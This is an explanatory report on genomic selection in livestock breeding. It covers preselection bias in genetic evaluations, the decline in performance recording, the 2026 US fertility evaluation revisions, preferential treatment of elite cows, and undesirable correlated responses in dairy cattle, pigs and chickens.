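Their daughters' records reflect this surplus, but a pedigree evaluation includes only part of it. The evaluation starts from the parent average and moves towards the daughters' results, moving further when there are more daughters. With 50 daughters per bull, a heritability of 0.36 and parents whose breeding values are known exactly, it moves 71% of the way. Moving only part of the way is right for a bull chosen at random, because an outstanding result is usually partly luck. But for the DNA-selected bulls, it includes only 0.62 of their surplus of 0.87 standard deviations, an underestimate of 0.25. With 500 daughters each, the underestimate would shrink to 0.03.

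The evaluation attributes the missing credit to something else. If most cows in a herd have DNA-selected fathers, for example, it may attribute their high yields to good feeding. It may also overestimate the bulls' mothers. *Measuring Genomic Pre-Selection in Theory and in Practice* (VanRaden and Wright, 2013) describes a US Holstein cow with 12 DNA-tested sons, of which breeders used two. For daughter pregnancy rate, those two were 1.6 percentage points better than expected from their pedigree. A son carries half of his mother's genes, so the evaluation doubles his surplus when estimating her merit. Once both sons had daughters with records, they would supply about 28% of the information on her. The expected error in her favour was therefore 0.28 × 2 × 1.6, or 0.9 percentage points, about half a standard deviation of true transmitting ability for that trait.

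Most errors were smaller. For the mothers of recently selected sons, VanRaden and Wright expected an average bias of $29 in net merit, with individual values from −$124 to $156. They also checked whether farmers were mating the best young bulls to DNA-selected cows, which would make the bulls look better than they were. They expected this to add more than $30 for only two of 50 top bulls.

### Adding the rejected bulls back

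Patry and Ducrocq (2011), in *Accounting for genomic pre-selection in national BLUP evaluations in dairy cattle*, measured the bias by simulation. They used the real pedigrees of French Holsteins to simulate breeding values, DNA predictions and daughters' records for udder depth (heritability 0.36) and foot angle (heritability 0.14). Each young bull came from a simulated family of four or ten full brothers, and only the brother with the best DNA prediction had daughters, about 50 on average.

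They then ran a pedigree evaluation that ignored the rejected brothers, and another that included them. The rejected bulls had no daughters, so Patry and Ducrocq converted each bull's DNA prediction into a pseudo-record, which the evaluation treated like a set of daughters' records. These are the average errors for the selected bulls, in genetic standard deviations:

| Trait | Bulls kept | Rejected bulls ignored | Rejected bulls included |
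|---|---|---|---|
| Udder depth | 25% | −0.146 | −0.019 |
| Udder depth | 10% | −0.227 | −0.030 |
| Foot angle | 25% | −0.214 | −0.011 |
| Foot angle | 10% | −0.338 | −0.020 |

A negative figure means the evaluation underrated the bulls. The bias was larger when selection was stricter and when heritability was lower, since daughters' records then get less weight relative to the parent average. The evaluation also underrated the daughters, by 0.04 to 0.14 standard deviations.

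Adding pseudo-records for the selected bulls alone barely reduced the bias. For udder depth with 25% of bulls kept, the bias fell only from 0.146 to 0.138, although the evaluation became more accurate. Without the rejected brothers' below-average predictions, the evaluation could not account for the survivors being the best of their families. The remedy also depended on accurate DNA predictions. When Patry and Ducrocq made the predictions for foot angle less accurate, a bias of 0.098 remained under the stricter selection even with pseudo-records for every bull.

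The method has practical drawbacks. An evaluation centre that feeds DNA predictions into the pedigree evaluation, then uses the results to refit the DNA predictions, counts the same information twice. Breeding companies may also be unwilling to share data on the bulls they reject. But uncorrected bias affects the next round of predictions, because many centres estimate marker effects from the pedigree evaluation's results. *Effects of national genomic preselection on the international genetic evaluations* explains that the bias can also spread to other countries' evaluations, because countries send their national breeding values to a centre in Sweden that combines them.

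### The trend in US Holsteins

Masuda and colleagues (2018) looked for the bias in real data. They evaluated the milk records of 21.5 million US Holstein cows twice, once with pedigree alone and once with the single-step method, which combines pedigree, DNA and performance in one calculation. For DNA-tested bulls, the two trends were parallel until the 2008 birth year and then diverged. The single-step average PTA for milk was 36 kg higher for bulls born in 2010 and 91 kg higher for DNA-tested cows born in 2012.

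Preselection bias would produce this pattern, but the comparison can't show which evaluation was right, because nobody knows the true breeding values of real cattle, and the single-step figures could have been too high. The cows' trends also began to separate around 2007, before official DNA predictions existed, so changes in which cows were tested probably explain some of the difference. The official US evaluations showed almost no such gap, because evaluators were already adjusting the PTAs of DNA-tested cows. Official gains were between those in the two sets of results. Preselection bias in a pedigree evaluation would make genetic progress since 2009 look too slow, so it can't explain the acceleration in the national records.

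### When single-step evaluation removes the bias

Jibrila, ten Napel and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the impact of preselection on subsequent single-step genomic BLUP evaluation*, point out that no earlier study had compared results from the same data with and without preselection. They simulated a breeding programme with 16,000 offspring per generation. In the last generation they kept 10% of males and 15% of females, or 5% and 12.5% in a stricter version, and deleted all information on the rest. The animals they kept then got their own performance records, and the researchers evaluated them again.

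At a heritability of 0.1, the pedigree evaluation underestimated DNA-selected survivors by 0.42 genetic standard deviations, or 0.50 in the stricter version. The single-step evaluation was off by 0.03 in both versions. In the first version, the breeding programme gained 1.12 standard deviations in a generation, but the pedigree evaluation showed a gain of only 0.47. With single-step evaluation, the true gain was 1.26 and the estimated gain was 1.28.

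This seems to contradict Patry and Ducrocq, who needed the rejected animals to remove the bias. The difference is that a single-step evaluation can see which genes each survivor inherited. If it also has good estimates of what those genes are worth, it can work out that a survivor is better than his parents' average without seeing his brothers. Jibrila, Vandenplas and colleagues, in *Avoiding preselection bias in subsequent single-step genomic BLUP evaluations*, tested what information this requires by removing one group's data at a time. The table gives the average amount by which the evaluation then underrated the survivors, at a heritability of 0.1:

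| Data left out of the new evaluation | Underestimate (genetic standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| DNA of the rejected animals | 0.03 |
| DNA of the survivors | 0.36 |
| DNA of the grandparents' generation | 0.12 |
| DNA of the grandparents' generation and of the parents' unselected siblings | 0.32 |
| All DNA except the survivors' | 0.45 |
| Performance records of the survivors | 0.10 |
| Performance records of the parents' generation | 0.20 |
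| Performance records of the parents' and grandparents' generations | 0.28 |
| Performance records of older generations | 0.01 |

The evaluation centre therefore has to keep the DNA profiles and performance records of the survivors and of the two generations that breeders used for the original prediction, including animals in those generations that were never chosen as parents. Dropping the DNA of the parents' unselected siblings as well as that of the grandparents' generation raised the bias from 0.12 to 0.32. The DNA of newly rejected animals mattered only if their parents had no DNA profiles, because the evaluation then had to infer the parents' genes from their offspring. In that case, keeping the rejected animals' DNA reduced the bias from 0.45 to 0.32.

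These simulations gave the single-step method an important advantage because the researchers preselected by DNA in only one generation. Every animal in the earlier generations had a performance record, so the evaluation could draw on two full generations of unfiltered data. A breeder who preselects for many generations eventually has no unfiltered data from recent ancestors.

### Evidence from pigs and chickens

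Jibrila, Vandenplas and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of genomic preselection on subsequent genetic evaluations with ssGBLUP*, tested repeated preselection on real data from two commercial pig lines. They removed every animal without offspring from the data, first in the latest generation only and then in all generations. In one line, this cut the number of pigs with performance records from 75,129 to 54,217 and then to 6,065. They evaluated growth, backfat and loin depth each time and checked the results against the performance of the pigs' offspring.

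The single-step evaluation lost a little accuracy, and its average error never exceeded 0.17 genetic standard deviations. When the pigs' own records were included, the largest errors were overestimates, which preselection should not cause, and the errors didn't grow consistently as the researchers deleted more animals. These results are reassuring, but the test was not a hard one. The pedigree evaluation had about as little bias, with a largest error of 0.18, probably because many survivors still had littermates with records. The company had also preselected the pigs before the study began, so the researchers had no unselected group for comparison.

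A simulation of meat chickens had a worse result. De Hollander, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Preselection on the Level of Bias and Accuracy*, simulated 40 rounds of selection with 9,000 chicks in each. In the strictest version, the breeder weighed all the chicks, kept 10% of males and 30% of females, and collected DNA only from those. The final evaluation used the single-step method and included the weights of the rejected chicks. When the breeder kept the heaviest chicks, the evaluation overstated progress in body weight by 57%. When the breeder instead ranked chicks on an index from a single-step evaluation, the overstatement was 23%, and fell to 6% when the breeder kept twice as many birds.

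Here the error ran in the opposite direction from the one Patry and Ducrocq described. De Hollander and colleagues suggest that the survivors included a disproportionate number of birds whose breeding values the evaluation had overestimated. Dairy companies also find that bulls' early DNA predictions often look too high once their daughters have records. VanRaden and Wright report that the top 50 young US bulls of 2010 had an average predicted net merit of $713, which had fallen to $560 by 2013. The average for the top 50 bulls that already had daughters in 2010 fell only from $563 to $542. Jibrila and colleagues say the reason for this pattern in dairy cattle is unclear. Preselection bias may contribute, because an evaluation that underrates bulls after their daughters have records would make their earlier predictions look too high.

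Single-step evaluation does not guarantee unbiased predictions. *Evaluating Adjusted ssGBLUP Models for Genomic Prediction and Matrix Compatibility*, a 2026 study of South African Holsteins, found substantial bias in every single-step model it tried. It names a small reference population and possible preselection as likely causes, but does not test either.

### Refitting a prediction after selecting on it

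*Inference about quantitative traits under selection* (Gianola, Fernando and Schön, 2022) treats the problem as one of missing data. In a classic example, two cows complete a first lactation and the farmer keeps only the better one for a second. An analyst with both first-lactation records can see why one cow has no second record. In general, an analyst can ignore selection if the chance that a record is missing depends only on data that remain in the analysis. An analyst who has data only on the cows the farmer kept must also model how the farmer chose them.

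Under that condition, a Bayesian analysis gives the same conclusions from a given data set whether or not selection took place. Gianola and colleagues argue that BLUP, the standard evaluation method, can still be biased, because selection changes which data sets can arise and BLUP's errors need not average zero across them. They therefore reject the inference, made by many geneticists, that BLUP stays unbiased as long as it includes all the records used for selection.

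Selection can distort a refitted prediction. Suppose variants A and B each add one unit of merit, and the combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab are equally common. A breeder correctly predicts that ab animals are the worst and discards them all. Among the survivors, animals with A average 1.5 units, while those without A average 1.0 because they all have B. An analyst who looks only at A would estimate its effect at 0.5, half the true value. An analyst who also has data on B can compare AB with aB and get the correct answer of 1.

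Selection also makes a good prediction look poor. If breeders keep the tenth of candidates with the highest predicted merit, and the prediction has an accuracy of 0.7, the correlation between predicted and true merit among the selected animals is only about 0.37, because their predictions are all similar. An evaluator who treated these animals as a random sample would conclude that the prediction had lost nearly half its accuracy.

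Choosing animals at random would avoid these problems but slow genetic improvement considerably. In the 2020 simulation by Jibrila and colleagues, random preselection caused no bias even in the pedigree evaluation. With single-step evaluation, however, random preselection cut the gain per generation from 1.26 standard deviations to 0.58. Breeders could lose less of this gain by recording a small random group alongside the animals they select.

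## Performance records after progeny testing declined

Evaluators can refit their DNA predictions only if someone keeps recording how new generations perform. Progeny testing used to provide these records, because breeding companies paid farmers to keep good records on each young bull's daughters. Once companies could rank calves by DNA, they had less reason to pay for the tests.

### Young bulls in general use

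Norman and colleagues report that companies classed 96% of the young bulls entering US service in 2008 as progeny-test bulls and 3% as genomic bulls. By 2013, the shares were 58% and 42%, and the number of progeny-test bulls had fallen from about 2,000 to 1,100.

Farmers also began using young bulls more widely. According to *Increased use of young bulls in dairy cattle breeding programs*, young bulls fathered 24% of US Holstein heifers born in 2007 and 40% of those born in 2011. By 2021, 71% of artificial inseminations in US dairy herds used bulls that had no daughters in milk yet, according to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which runs the national evaluations.

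Performance records still arrive because farmers milk a bull's daughters whether or not he is being progeny tested. But he is about four years old when his first daughters begin producing milk. Extension Foundation's *Genomic Selection Has Changed Dairy Sire Selection* notes that better bulls will replace many sires before those sires' daughters complete a first lactation. A popular bull may eventually have far more recorded daughters than the hundred or so in a progeny test. Evaluators can then estimate his merit very precisely, but often too late to help farmers decide whether to use him.

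### Who pays for the records

Nearly 10,000 US herds supply the national database with performance data on almost four million cows a year. But *The future of phenomics in dairy cattle breeding* (Cole, Eaglen and colleagues, 2020) reports that enrolment in milk recording has been falling. Farmers who contribute no records can buy the same improved bulls as those who do, and according to the paper, nobody has found a good solution to this. The US system gives participants a discount on DNA tests, which helps somewhat.

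Farmers also have little reason to measure new traits that milk buyers don't pay for, such as the qualities that make milk better for cheese, and buyers can't set up a payment scheme until someone has collected the data.

Record counts therefore vary enormously between traits. In April 2026 the US evaluations used more than 100 million fertility records, roughly 9,000 times the 11,900 they used for feed efficiency. Farmers record insemination and calving dates as part of their normal work, but measuring feed efficiency usually means weighing what each cow eats. If the heritability of feed efficiency were 0.2 (for illustration), the accuracy formula with 15,000 independent segments would give an accuracy of about 0.37 for 11,900 records. Reaching 0.7 would take about 72,000 records.

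Traits that nobody records can get worse without breeders noticing. Evaluators can also misinterpret the records they do have, even 100 million of them, as happened with fertility in the United States.

### Why the fertility predictions drifted

CDCB's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) describes a two-year review of the fertility evaluations that began in February 2024, after evaluators noticed seasonal swings in the predictions and genetic trends that moved in unexpected directions. Young bulls' PTAs also kept falling. New daughters' records should raise about half of bulls' PTAs and lower the other half, but more than 55% fell at each main run from December 2023 to December 2024. The excess was small, but random changes would not keep going in the same direction.

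One cause was an outdated assumption in daughter pregnancy rate, the main fertility trait. Farmers deliberately wait after a cow calves before inseminating her again. When evaluators introduced the trait in 2003, they assumed every farm waited 50 days, with a 20-day grace period. Many farms now wait longer, and some set different waiting periods for first-time mothers and older cows.

Suppose one farm starts inseminating cows 50 days after calving and another starts at 80 days, and on both farms a typical cow conceives 30 days later. The cows are equally fertile, but a calculation that assumes a 50-day wait for every farm makes the second farm's cows appear to take 60 days. Evaluators compare cows with herdmates, which should cancel much of this difference but may not cancel all of it, particularly when the waiting period differs between younger and older cows in the same herd. CDCB concluded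 that the old system could attribute some effects of management to genetics, making the genetic trend look flat or even negative.

More farmers were also using hormones to synchronise cows' cycles, semen sorted to produce mostly female calves, and semen from beef bulls. In 2024, only 43% of recorded inseminations of cows used Holstein bulls, while 29% used Angus, a beef breed (McWhorter, 2025, *Modern Herds, Modern Hurdles*). Evaluators already adjusted conception rates for the type of semen, but not for the bull's breed.

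The steady fall of young bulls had a different explanation, which McWhorter illustrates with two females born in the same month:

| Event | More fertile female | Less fertile female |
|---|---|---|
| Born | March 2022 | March 2022 |
| First inseminated | June 2023 | June 2023 |
| Conceives | July 2023 | August 2023 |
| Calves | April 2024 | May 2024 |
| Conceives again | July 2024 | October 2024 |
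| Pregnancy confirmed by the November 2024 cut-off | Yes | No |
| Record used in the December 2024 evaluation | Yes | No |

A bull's first fertility records therefore came disproportionately from his most fertile daughters. His PTA started too high and fell as records from his less fertile daughters arrived. This differs from preselection bias, which arises from the choice of bulls, but both are problems of missing data. Whether a daughter's record was missing depended on her fertility, so evaluators could not safely ignore the missing records.

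An earlier drop in young bulls' evaluations had a different cause. In April 2018, fertility PTAs fell in all breeds, and they fell most for young bulls. Evaluators traced the drop to how their model grouped animals by year and corrected the model that August, according to The Bullvine's *US Fertility Evaluations Update April 2019* (2019).

### The August 2026 repairs

The review led to ten changes, which CDCB introduced in August 2026. The main ones were:

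- **Waiting period.** Evaluators now estimate it separately for each herd and year, and for first-time mothers and older cows. They set it at the number of days after calving by which 20% of the group have had their first insemination.
- **Late records.** They hold back a daughter's records until 36 months after her birth, so that more and less fertile daughters enter the evaluation closer together. In McWhorter's example, neither record would count before March 2025.
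- **Inseminations.** They adjust conception rates for the breed of the bull used, and for inseminations repeated within 10 to 17 days.
- **A new trait.** First service to conception measures the days from a cow's first insemination to her pregnancy, so it doesn't depend on an assumed waiting period.
- **Heritability.** They re-estimated it from the last ten years of data, and the figure for daughter pregnancy rate rose from 1.4% to 2.9%.

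The higher heritability makes each record more informative. A hundred daughters would give an accuracy of 0.65 by the progeny-test formula, compared with 0.51 at the old heritability.

Under the 36-month rule, a young bull must wait for one or two more of the year's three main runs before his daughters can affect his fertility PTA. Breeders who use a bull before his daughters have records must therefore rely on DNA for another four to eight months. In Dairy Herd Management's *The New Math of Merit* (2026), Katie Schmitt of CDCB replies that DNA makes many predictions highly reliable even before daughters' records arrive. This is less reassuring for fertility than for milk yield, because fertility has low heritability.

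CDCB's *August 2026 Evaluation Recap* (2026) reports that the average PTA for daughter pregnancy rate among Holstein bulls rose by 1.22 percentage points between April and August 2026. An earlier USDA study equated one point with four fewer days between calving and conception, so the revision corresponds to about five fewer days per daughter. The increase came from changes to the evaluation, mainly in how it separates genetics from management, and not from cows becoming more fertile. The long-term genetic trend now rises, so the slight fall in daughter pregnancy rate previously reported for Holstein cows born between 2015 and 2020 may have been partly or wholly an artefact of the earlier method.

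Bulls' rankings for daughter pregnancy rate also changed. In a July supplement, CDCB reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.83 between the old and new rankings, with the largest changes among young bulls without daughters. A farmer who chose bulls mainly for fertility could have bought quite different ones under the new system. Rankings on the lifetime merit indexes hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99, because fertility is only one of many traits in them.

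The evaluators tested the changes on seven consecutive runs and found that young bulls' PTAs rose and fell more evenly. The new evaluations also passed the tests of Interbull, an international organisation that validates national evaluations. This is good evidence that the predictions are more stable. CDCB adds that the new upward trend matches what farmers observe, but that is weaker evidence because better management has also improved fertility on farms. Nobody has a direct measurement of the cows' true breeding values, which would show how much of the improvement is genetic.

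### An impossible value in a new trait

The August 2026 run also introduced predictions of calves' resistance to respiratory disease. According to CDCB's *Calf Health* (2026), researchers developed the trait from more than 768,000 records entered by farmers and estimated its heritability at 2.2%. Before the release, PTAs for Holstein bulls with reliable evaluations ranged from −8.0 to +6.8 percentage points.

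Then a large batch of new calf records arrived, and one bull received a value of 22%. About 89% of Holstein calves and 82% of Jersey calves are expected to stay free of respiratory problems, so adding 22 points to either average would give more than 100%. CDCB flagged a few other bulls with very high or low values and began looking for ways to change the model to suit the larger data set.

CDCB doesn't include new traits in its lifetime merit indexes at launch, and it cited this bull as a reason for the policy. Farmers could see his strange value, but the index gave the new trait no weight, so the value could not directly raise his net merit. The delay gives evaluators time to find such faults before breeders select on a trait through the main index, though breeders can still select on the published PTA directly.

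### Preferential treatment of valuable cows

Owners can distort records by treating some cows better than their herdmates. Wiggans, Cooper and colleagues, in *Adjustment of traditional cow evaluations to improve accuracy of genomic predictions*, call this preferential treatment and note that high prices for top-ranked cows make a superior evaluation valuable. Owners may do this honestly, since someone who has paid a lot for a heifer has good reason to feed and house her well. But if evaluators attribute the effect of better care to genetics, they overrate the cow and her relatives. If her record enters the reference population, it also distorts the estimated marker effects.

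Dassonneville, Baur and colleagues (2012), in *Inclusion of cow records in genomic evaluations and impact on bias*, measured the problem in three French breeds. They compared 11,884 elite cows, which breeding companies had DNA-tested as possible mothers of bulls, with 7,032 cows chosen to represent ordinary herds. They fitted the DNA predictions to bulls' daughter records alone, then added the cows' own records and measured how much the cows' predicted breeding values changed. They did this for milk yield, which an owner can raise with better feeding, and for somatic cell count, which preferential treatment is unlikely to affect.

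These are the average changes in genetic standard deviations:

| Breed | Milk, elite cows | Milk, ordinary cows | Cell count, elite cows | Cell count, ordinary cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Normande | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Holstein | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Adding the elite cows' own milk records raised the predictions for more than three-quarters of them. In Normandes, the average increase exceeded that of ordinary cows by 0.29 standard deviations, or about 170 kg of milk. The groups differed little for cell count. The companies had tested the elite cows before their first calving, so they could not have chosen the cows for their own milk yields. Preferential treatment is the most likely explanation, although Dassonneville and colleagues could not rule out that their model's initial predictions for the elite cows were too low.

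Canada and a group of European countries at first left cows out of the reference population, while US evaluators included them but found that the records of highly selected cows did not improve the predictions. The dairy geneticist Cassell explains that the evaluators then rescaled these cows' predicted transmitting abilities (PTAs) to resemble those of bulls with similar pedigrees, which made the records useful. In April 2011 they extended the adjustment to all Holstein, Jersey and Brown Swiss cows. Dassonneville and colleagues point out that such adjustments are limited because evaluators can't tell a cow that inherited unusually good genes from one that received unusually good care.

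Bulls' daughter records can be distorted in the same way. The Canadian Dairy Network (CDN) explained in 2014 that companies often reserved the first semen from top young bulls for elite cows or sold it at very high prices. The resulting daughters received exceptional care and were also the first to have records. CDN found that the best warning sign was the share of a bull's recorded daughters born from embryo transfer. For each percentage point above 30%, CDN cut the bull's daughter-based evaluation by 5.5 kg of milk, with similar cuts for other traits. A bull whose daughters all came from embryo transfer would lose 385 kg. CDN also adjusted cow evaluations that were implausibly far from what the cows' pedigrees predicted.

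### Dedicated herds or ordinary farms

One way to avoid these distortions is to pay selected herds to record everything carefully, as Schaeffer proposed in 2006 for about 10,000 cows. Staff could treat the cows alike and include some whose parents had not been chosen by DNA. They could also measure traits that are expensive to record, which the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding notes can be recorded on just a small, carefully chosen group of DNA-tested animals. UW–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post genomic era* suggests using this approach for hormone measurements that reflect a cow's fertility more directly than her insemination records. It also calls for more standardised breeding records, since a pregnancy after a scheduled insemination may reflect different biology from one after a farmer notices a cow is in heat.

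Dassonneville and colleagues expected ordinary farms to supply most of the records evaluators need. They thought cheaper chips would lead farmers to test many commercial heifers, and that most of these animals' records would probably be unbiased because their owners had no reason to favour them. The fertility revision supports this only in part. Evaluators drew wrong conclusions from ordinary records for years, but they corrected the error using other farm records, such as the dates of first inseminations.

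For traits with low heritability, ordinary farms have the advantage over a dedicated herd because they supply many more records. Even if careful recording in a dedicated herd of 10,000 cows raised a trait's heritability from 0.03 to 0.10, the accuracy would be only 0.25, compared with 0.82 from a million ordinary records. Such a herd could help evaluators detect errors in farm data, but it could not replace those data.

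Feed intake is different because few farms can measure it. Cole and colleagues suggest using cameras to estimate how much cows eat, and infrared analysis of routine milk samples to predict other traits that are expensive to measure. In one five-country study they cite, infrared predictions explained 57% of the variation in cows' methane emissions in cross-validation. Evaluators who used such estimates would be fitting one prediction to another, so they would still need direct measurements from some cows to check both. Cole and colleagues also warn that many sensor companies keep their methods secret and that few independent researchers have the means to validate them.

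## Traits that worsened while the selected traits improved

When breeders select on the traits they predict, other traits change as well. A gene that raises milk yield may also affect fertility, and a cow that puts more energy into milk may have less left for fighting infection. Geneticists call the resulting change in an unselected trait a correlated response, whether it is helpful or harmful.

### How selection on one trait changes another

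The size of a correlated response depends on the genetic correlation, which measures how far the genetic effects on two traits go together, from −1 to +1. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the textbook formula for animals chosen on their own performance. With both changes measured in genetic standard deviations, it amounts to:

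change in the other trait = gain in the selected trait × genetic correlation

In the earlier illustration of the breeder's equation, the selected trait gained 0.28 standard deviations a year with progeny testing and 0.60 with DNA prediction. Suppose that trait is milk yield, that it has a genetic correlation of −0.3 with a fertility trait nobody records, and that better feeding and management improve fertility by the equivalent of 0.10 standard deviations a year.

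| Yearly change (genetic standard deviations) | Progeny testing | DNA prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Milk yield, genetic | +0.28 | +0.60 |
| Fertility, genetic | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| Fertility, from better management | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Fertility, as farmers see it | +0.02 | −0.08 |

Each extra unit of milk gained through selection lowers fertility by the same amount, with or without DNA prediction. But with DNA prediction, fertility falls more than twice as fast, and better management no longer makes up for the loss.

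Genetic correlations between traits come from pleiotropy and linkage. In pleiotropy, a single gene affects both traits. DGAT1, for example, raises milk fat and lowers milk volume and protein. In linkage, genes for the two traits are close together on a chromosome and usually pass to the offspring together.

Rauw and colleagues also describe resource allocation theory, which could explain why production so often conflicts with health and reproduction. An animal has a limited supply of energy and nutrients, and it can't use what goes to growth or milk for anything else. Selection for production changes how the animal divides this supply, and traits outside the breeding goal are likely to be the first to receive less. The animal may do well until it faces an infection or a heatwave and has too little in reserve.

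The conflict is weaker when animals can produce more by eating more. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection* describes how the same rise in productivity could come from different mixes of higher intake and diverted energy, depending on how much energy is available.

### Evidence from before genomic selection

Rauw and colleagues drew on more than 100 publications about undesirable effects of selection in meat chickens (broilers), pigs and dairy cattle. The effects were most striking in broilers, which breeders had selected almost entirely for body weight at a given age. One study compared a commercial strain from 1991 with an unselected line dating from 1957. By 42 days, 9.7% of the commercial birds had died, compared with 2.2% of the unselected ones, and 47.5% had a leg bone disorder, compared with 1.2%. The two lines came from different populations, so selection may not explain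 the whole difference. Turkey breeders had made males so heavy that they injured the hens when mating, so the breeders had to switch entirely to artificial insemination.

The results for dairy cattle were less consistent. In one experiment, cows from a line selected for milk for 20 years gave 10,814 kg per lactation, compared with 6,912 kg for unselected cows. The selected cows took 217 days to conceive after calving, compared with 74 for the unselected cows, but each group had only ten cows. In a larger experiment with 1,056 Jerseys, the figures were 110 and 99 days, and an experiment with 625 Holsteins found no significant difference in the trend over time. Rauw and colleagues were looking for undesirable effects, so their review can't show how common such effects are.

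They warned that DNA techniques might speed up both production gains and the accompanying harm, and saw broilers as an early example of what could happen in other species. Selecting for other traits as well as production might prevent that harm. Breeders who waited for problems to appear would react late, since genetic trends in commercial animals could take five to ten years to follow a change of programme.

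### Why sparsely recorded traits are at risk

Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection*, argue that genomic selection has increased the risk of other traits worsening as the selected traits improve. In their account, breeders first selected for production, and fertility and health declined while better management hid part of the damage. Breeders then added these traits to their selection indexes, which helped offset the decline. Genomic selection speeds up all genetic trends, especially those for well-recorded, highly heritable traits, which are usually production traits. Traits with plenty of records can still improve, but because management improves no faster than before, traits with few or no records may decline faster than farmers can compensate.

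In *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, Misztal and Lourenco estimate that cattle breeders have about one fertility record for every performance record, pig breeders one for every 15, and breeders of laying hens one for every 200. In their example of a pig population with 1,000 sows per generation and 15 piglets per sow, breeders improve growth by 0.65 phenotypic standard deviations per generation but improve the number of piglets born dead by only 0.02. Misztal and Lourenco therefore expect more problems in pigs and poultry than in dairy cattle. Early deaths are especially hard to select against, because an animal that dies before anyone takes a DNA sample can't help evaluators predict which others are at risk.

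Misztal and Lourenco also list problems that people in the industry have reported informally:

- poorer sow survival in pigs
- worse feet and legs in beef cattle
- short teats, more calf deaths and greater sensitivity to heat in dairy cattle
- weaker disease resistance in several species

These reports include no rates or comparison groups, so they are reasons to investigate rather than measurements. They also don't show whether the cause is pleiotropy or harmful recessive genes, which affect only animals that inherit two copies.

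Some breeding companies treat sow deaths as partly genetic. PigCHAMP's *A Holistic Approach to Breeding for Enhanced Sow Longevity* reports that Topigs Norsvin has selected for sow longevity for over a decade and also selects against leg problems and prolapse. This is the company's description of its own programme, and it doesn't show whether DNA selection made sow survival worse.

Heat sensitivity is better documented, although the research began before genomic selection. Geneticists combined milk records with weather-station data and estimated a genetic correlation of about −0.4 between milk yield and heat tolerance. A 2011 national evaluation of 9 million Holsteins indicated that selection was reducing heat tolerance. Misztal and Lourenco add that selection for fertility and survival partly offset this. Farmers responded with better sprinklers and fans.

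The only side-by-side evidence comes from the Hy-Line hens. Their rate of saleable eggs fell only in the genomic line, which the researchers at first selected without records of that trait. This fits the argument, but it could be chance.

### Changing correlations in pigs

The worked example assumed a fixed genetic correlation. Hidalgo, Tsuruta and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in genetic parameters for fitness and growth traits in pigs*, found that it can change within a few years. They analysed one commercial line with about 150,000 growth records and just over 20,000 records for each of three fitness traits, one related to litter size (prolificacy) and two to litter survival. They estimated the genetics separately for overlapping periods of three or four years. These are the results of the analysis that included DNA, for one of the two growth traits:

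| Estimate | 2009–2011 | 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability of growth | 35.1% | 16.5% |
| Correlation of growth with prolificacy | −0.31 | −0.58 |
| Correlation of growth with the first survival trait | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Correlation of growth with the second survival trait | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Later papers by members of the same group summarise this as a correlation that became 50% more negative. For the four pairings of growth with prolificacy or the first survival trait, the published figures imply that the correlation became 56 to 87% more negative.

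Hidalgo and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a loss of genetic variance, as the formula for a genetic correlation helps explain:

genetic correlation = genetic covariance / (genetic standard deviation of trait 1 × genetic standard deviation of trait 2)

The covariance, which measures how much the two traits vary together, stayed about the same while the genetic variance in growth shrank. If that variance halved and nothing else changed, a correlation of −0.31 would become −0.44. Selection for growth alone would then reduce prolificacy twice as much for each kilogram gained. The estimated change was larger, but the last period had only about 6,000 prolificacy records, so some of it may be estimation error.

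Theory also predicts that selecting for several traits at once makes the correlations between them less favourable. A breeder accepts a pig with ordinary growth only if its predicted litters are excellent, and one with ordinary predicted litters only if its growth is excellent. The two traits are therefore more negatively correlated among the chosen parents than among all the candidates. The Bulmer effect reduces variation within a single trait in much the same way.

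Genomic selection may have sped up these changes, but the study can't establish that it did, because the company began selecting effectively on DNA only around 2014 and there was no comparison line. Hidalgo and colleagues also cite research on Australian Holsteins in which the genetic correlation between milk yield and survival fell from 0.45 in 1993–1994 to −0.15 in 2009–2010, mostly before genomic selection.

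The pigs' breeding goal included prolificacy and the first survival trait, and both improved throughout. Gains in growth did not slow, possibly because more DNA tests made the predictions more accurate. The study is evidence that the trade-off was getting harder, but not that the pigs were becoming less fit.

### Mixed results in chickens

Results from broilers only partly match those from pigs. Richter, Hidalgo and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretive Summary*, report that heritabilities fell in a commercial population under genomic selection, while genetic correlations varied "with no major changes over time". The heritability of weight gain fell from 0.18 to 0.11. The correlation between weight gain and a disorder of the thigh bone stayed weak, moving from −0.17 to −0.06. The estimated marker effects changed considerably, which is another reason to refit predictions with recent records.

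Sosa-Madrid, Maniatis and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic Variance Estimation over Time in Broiler Breeding Programmes*, followed another commercial population for 23 years of selection on several traits. Genetic variance fluctuated but did not decline overall.

Misztal and Gowane (2025), in *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity*, cite both broiler studies as finding changes similar to those in the pigs. The comparison is reasonable for the falling heritabilities in Richter's birds, but neither study's summary says that correlations generally worsened. The clearest evidence so far that correlations worsened under genomic selection comes from a single pig line.

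A correlation can also change because the meaning of a trait changes. Misztal and Gowane give the example of thinness in Holsteins. When cows produced less milk, a thin cow had usually put her energy into milk instead of fat, and thin cows tended to have longer productive lives. As yields rose, cows needed body fat to get through the period when they use more energy than they eat, and the correlation between thinness and length of productive life turned negative.

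### Detecting a worsening trade-off

Breeders need current correlations to set index weights, but standard methods are slow with large amounts of DNA data. Misztal and Gowane mention an analysis of 39,000 DNA-tested animals that took several months. Their quicker method withholds the newest generation's records, predicts those animals' production from older data, and checks how well the production predictions match the same animals' fitness records:

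genetic correlation = correlation between production predictions and fitness records / (accuracy of the production predictions × square root of the heritability of fitness)

Suppose predictions with an accuracy of 0.8 have a correlation of only −0.08 with records of a fitness trait, and the trait's heritability is 0.10. The genetic correlation is then −0.32, so a serious genetic conflict can show up as only a very weak correlation in the raw records.

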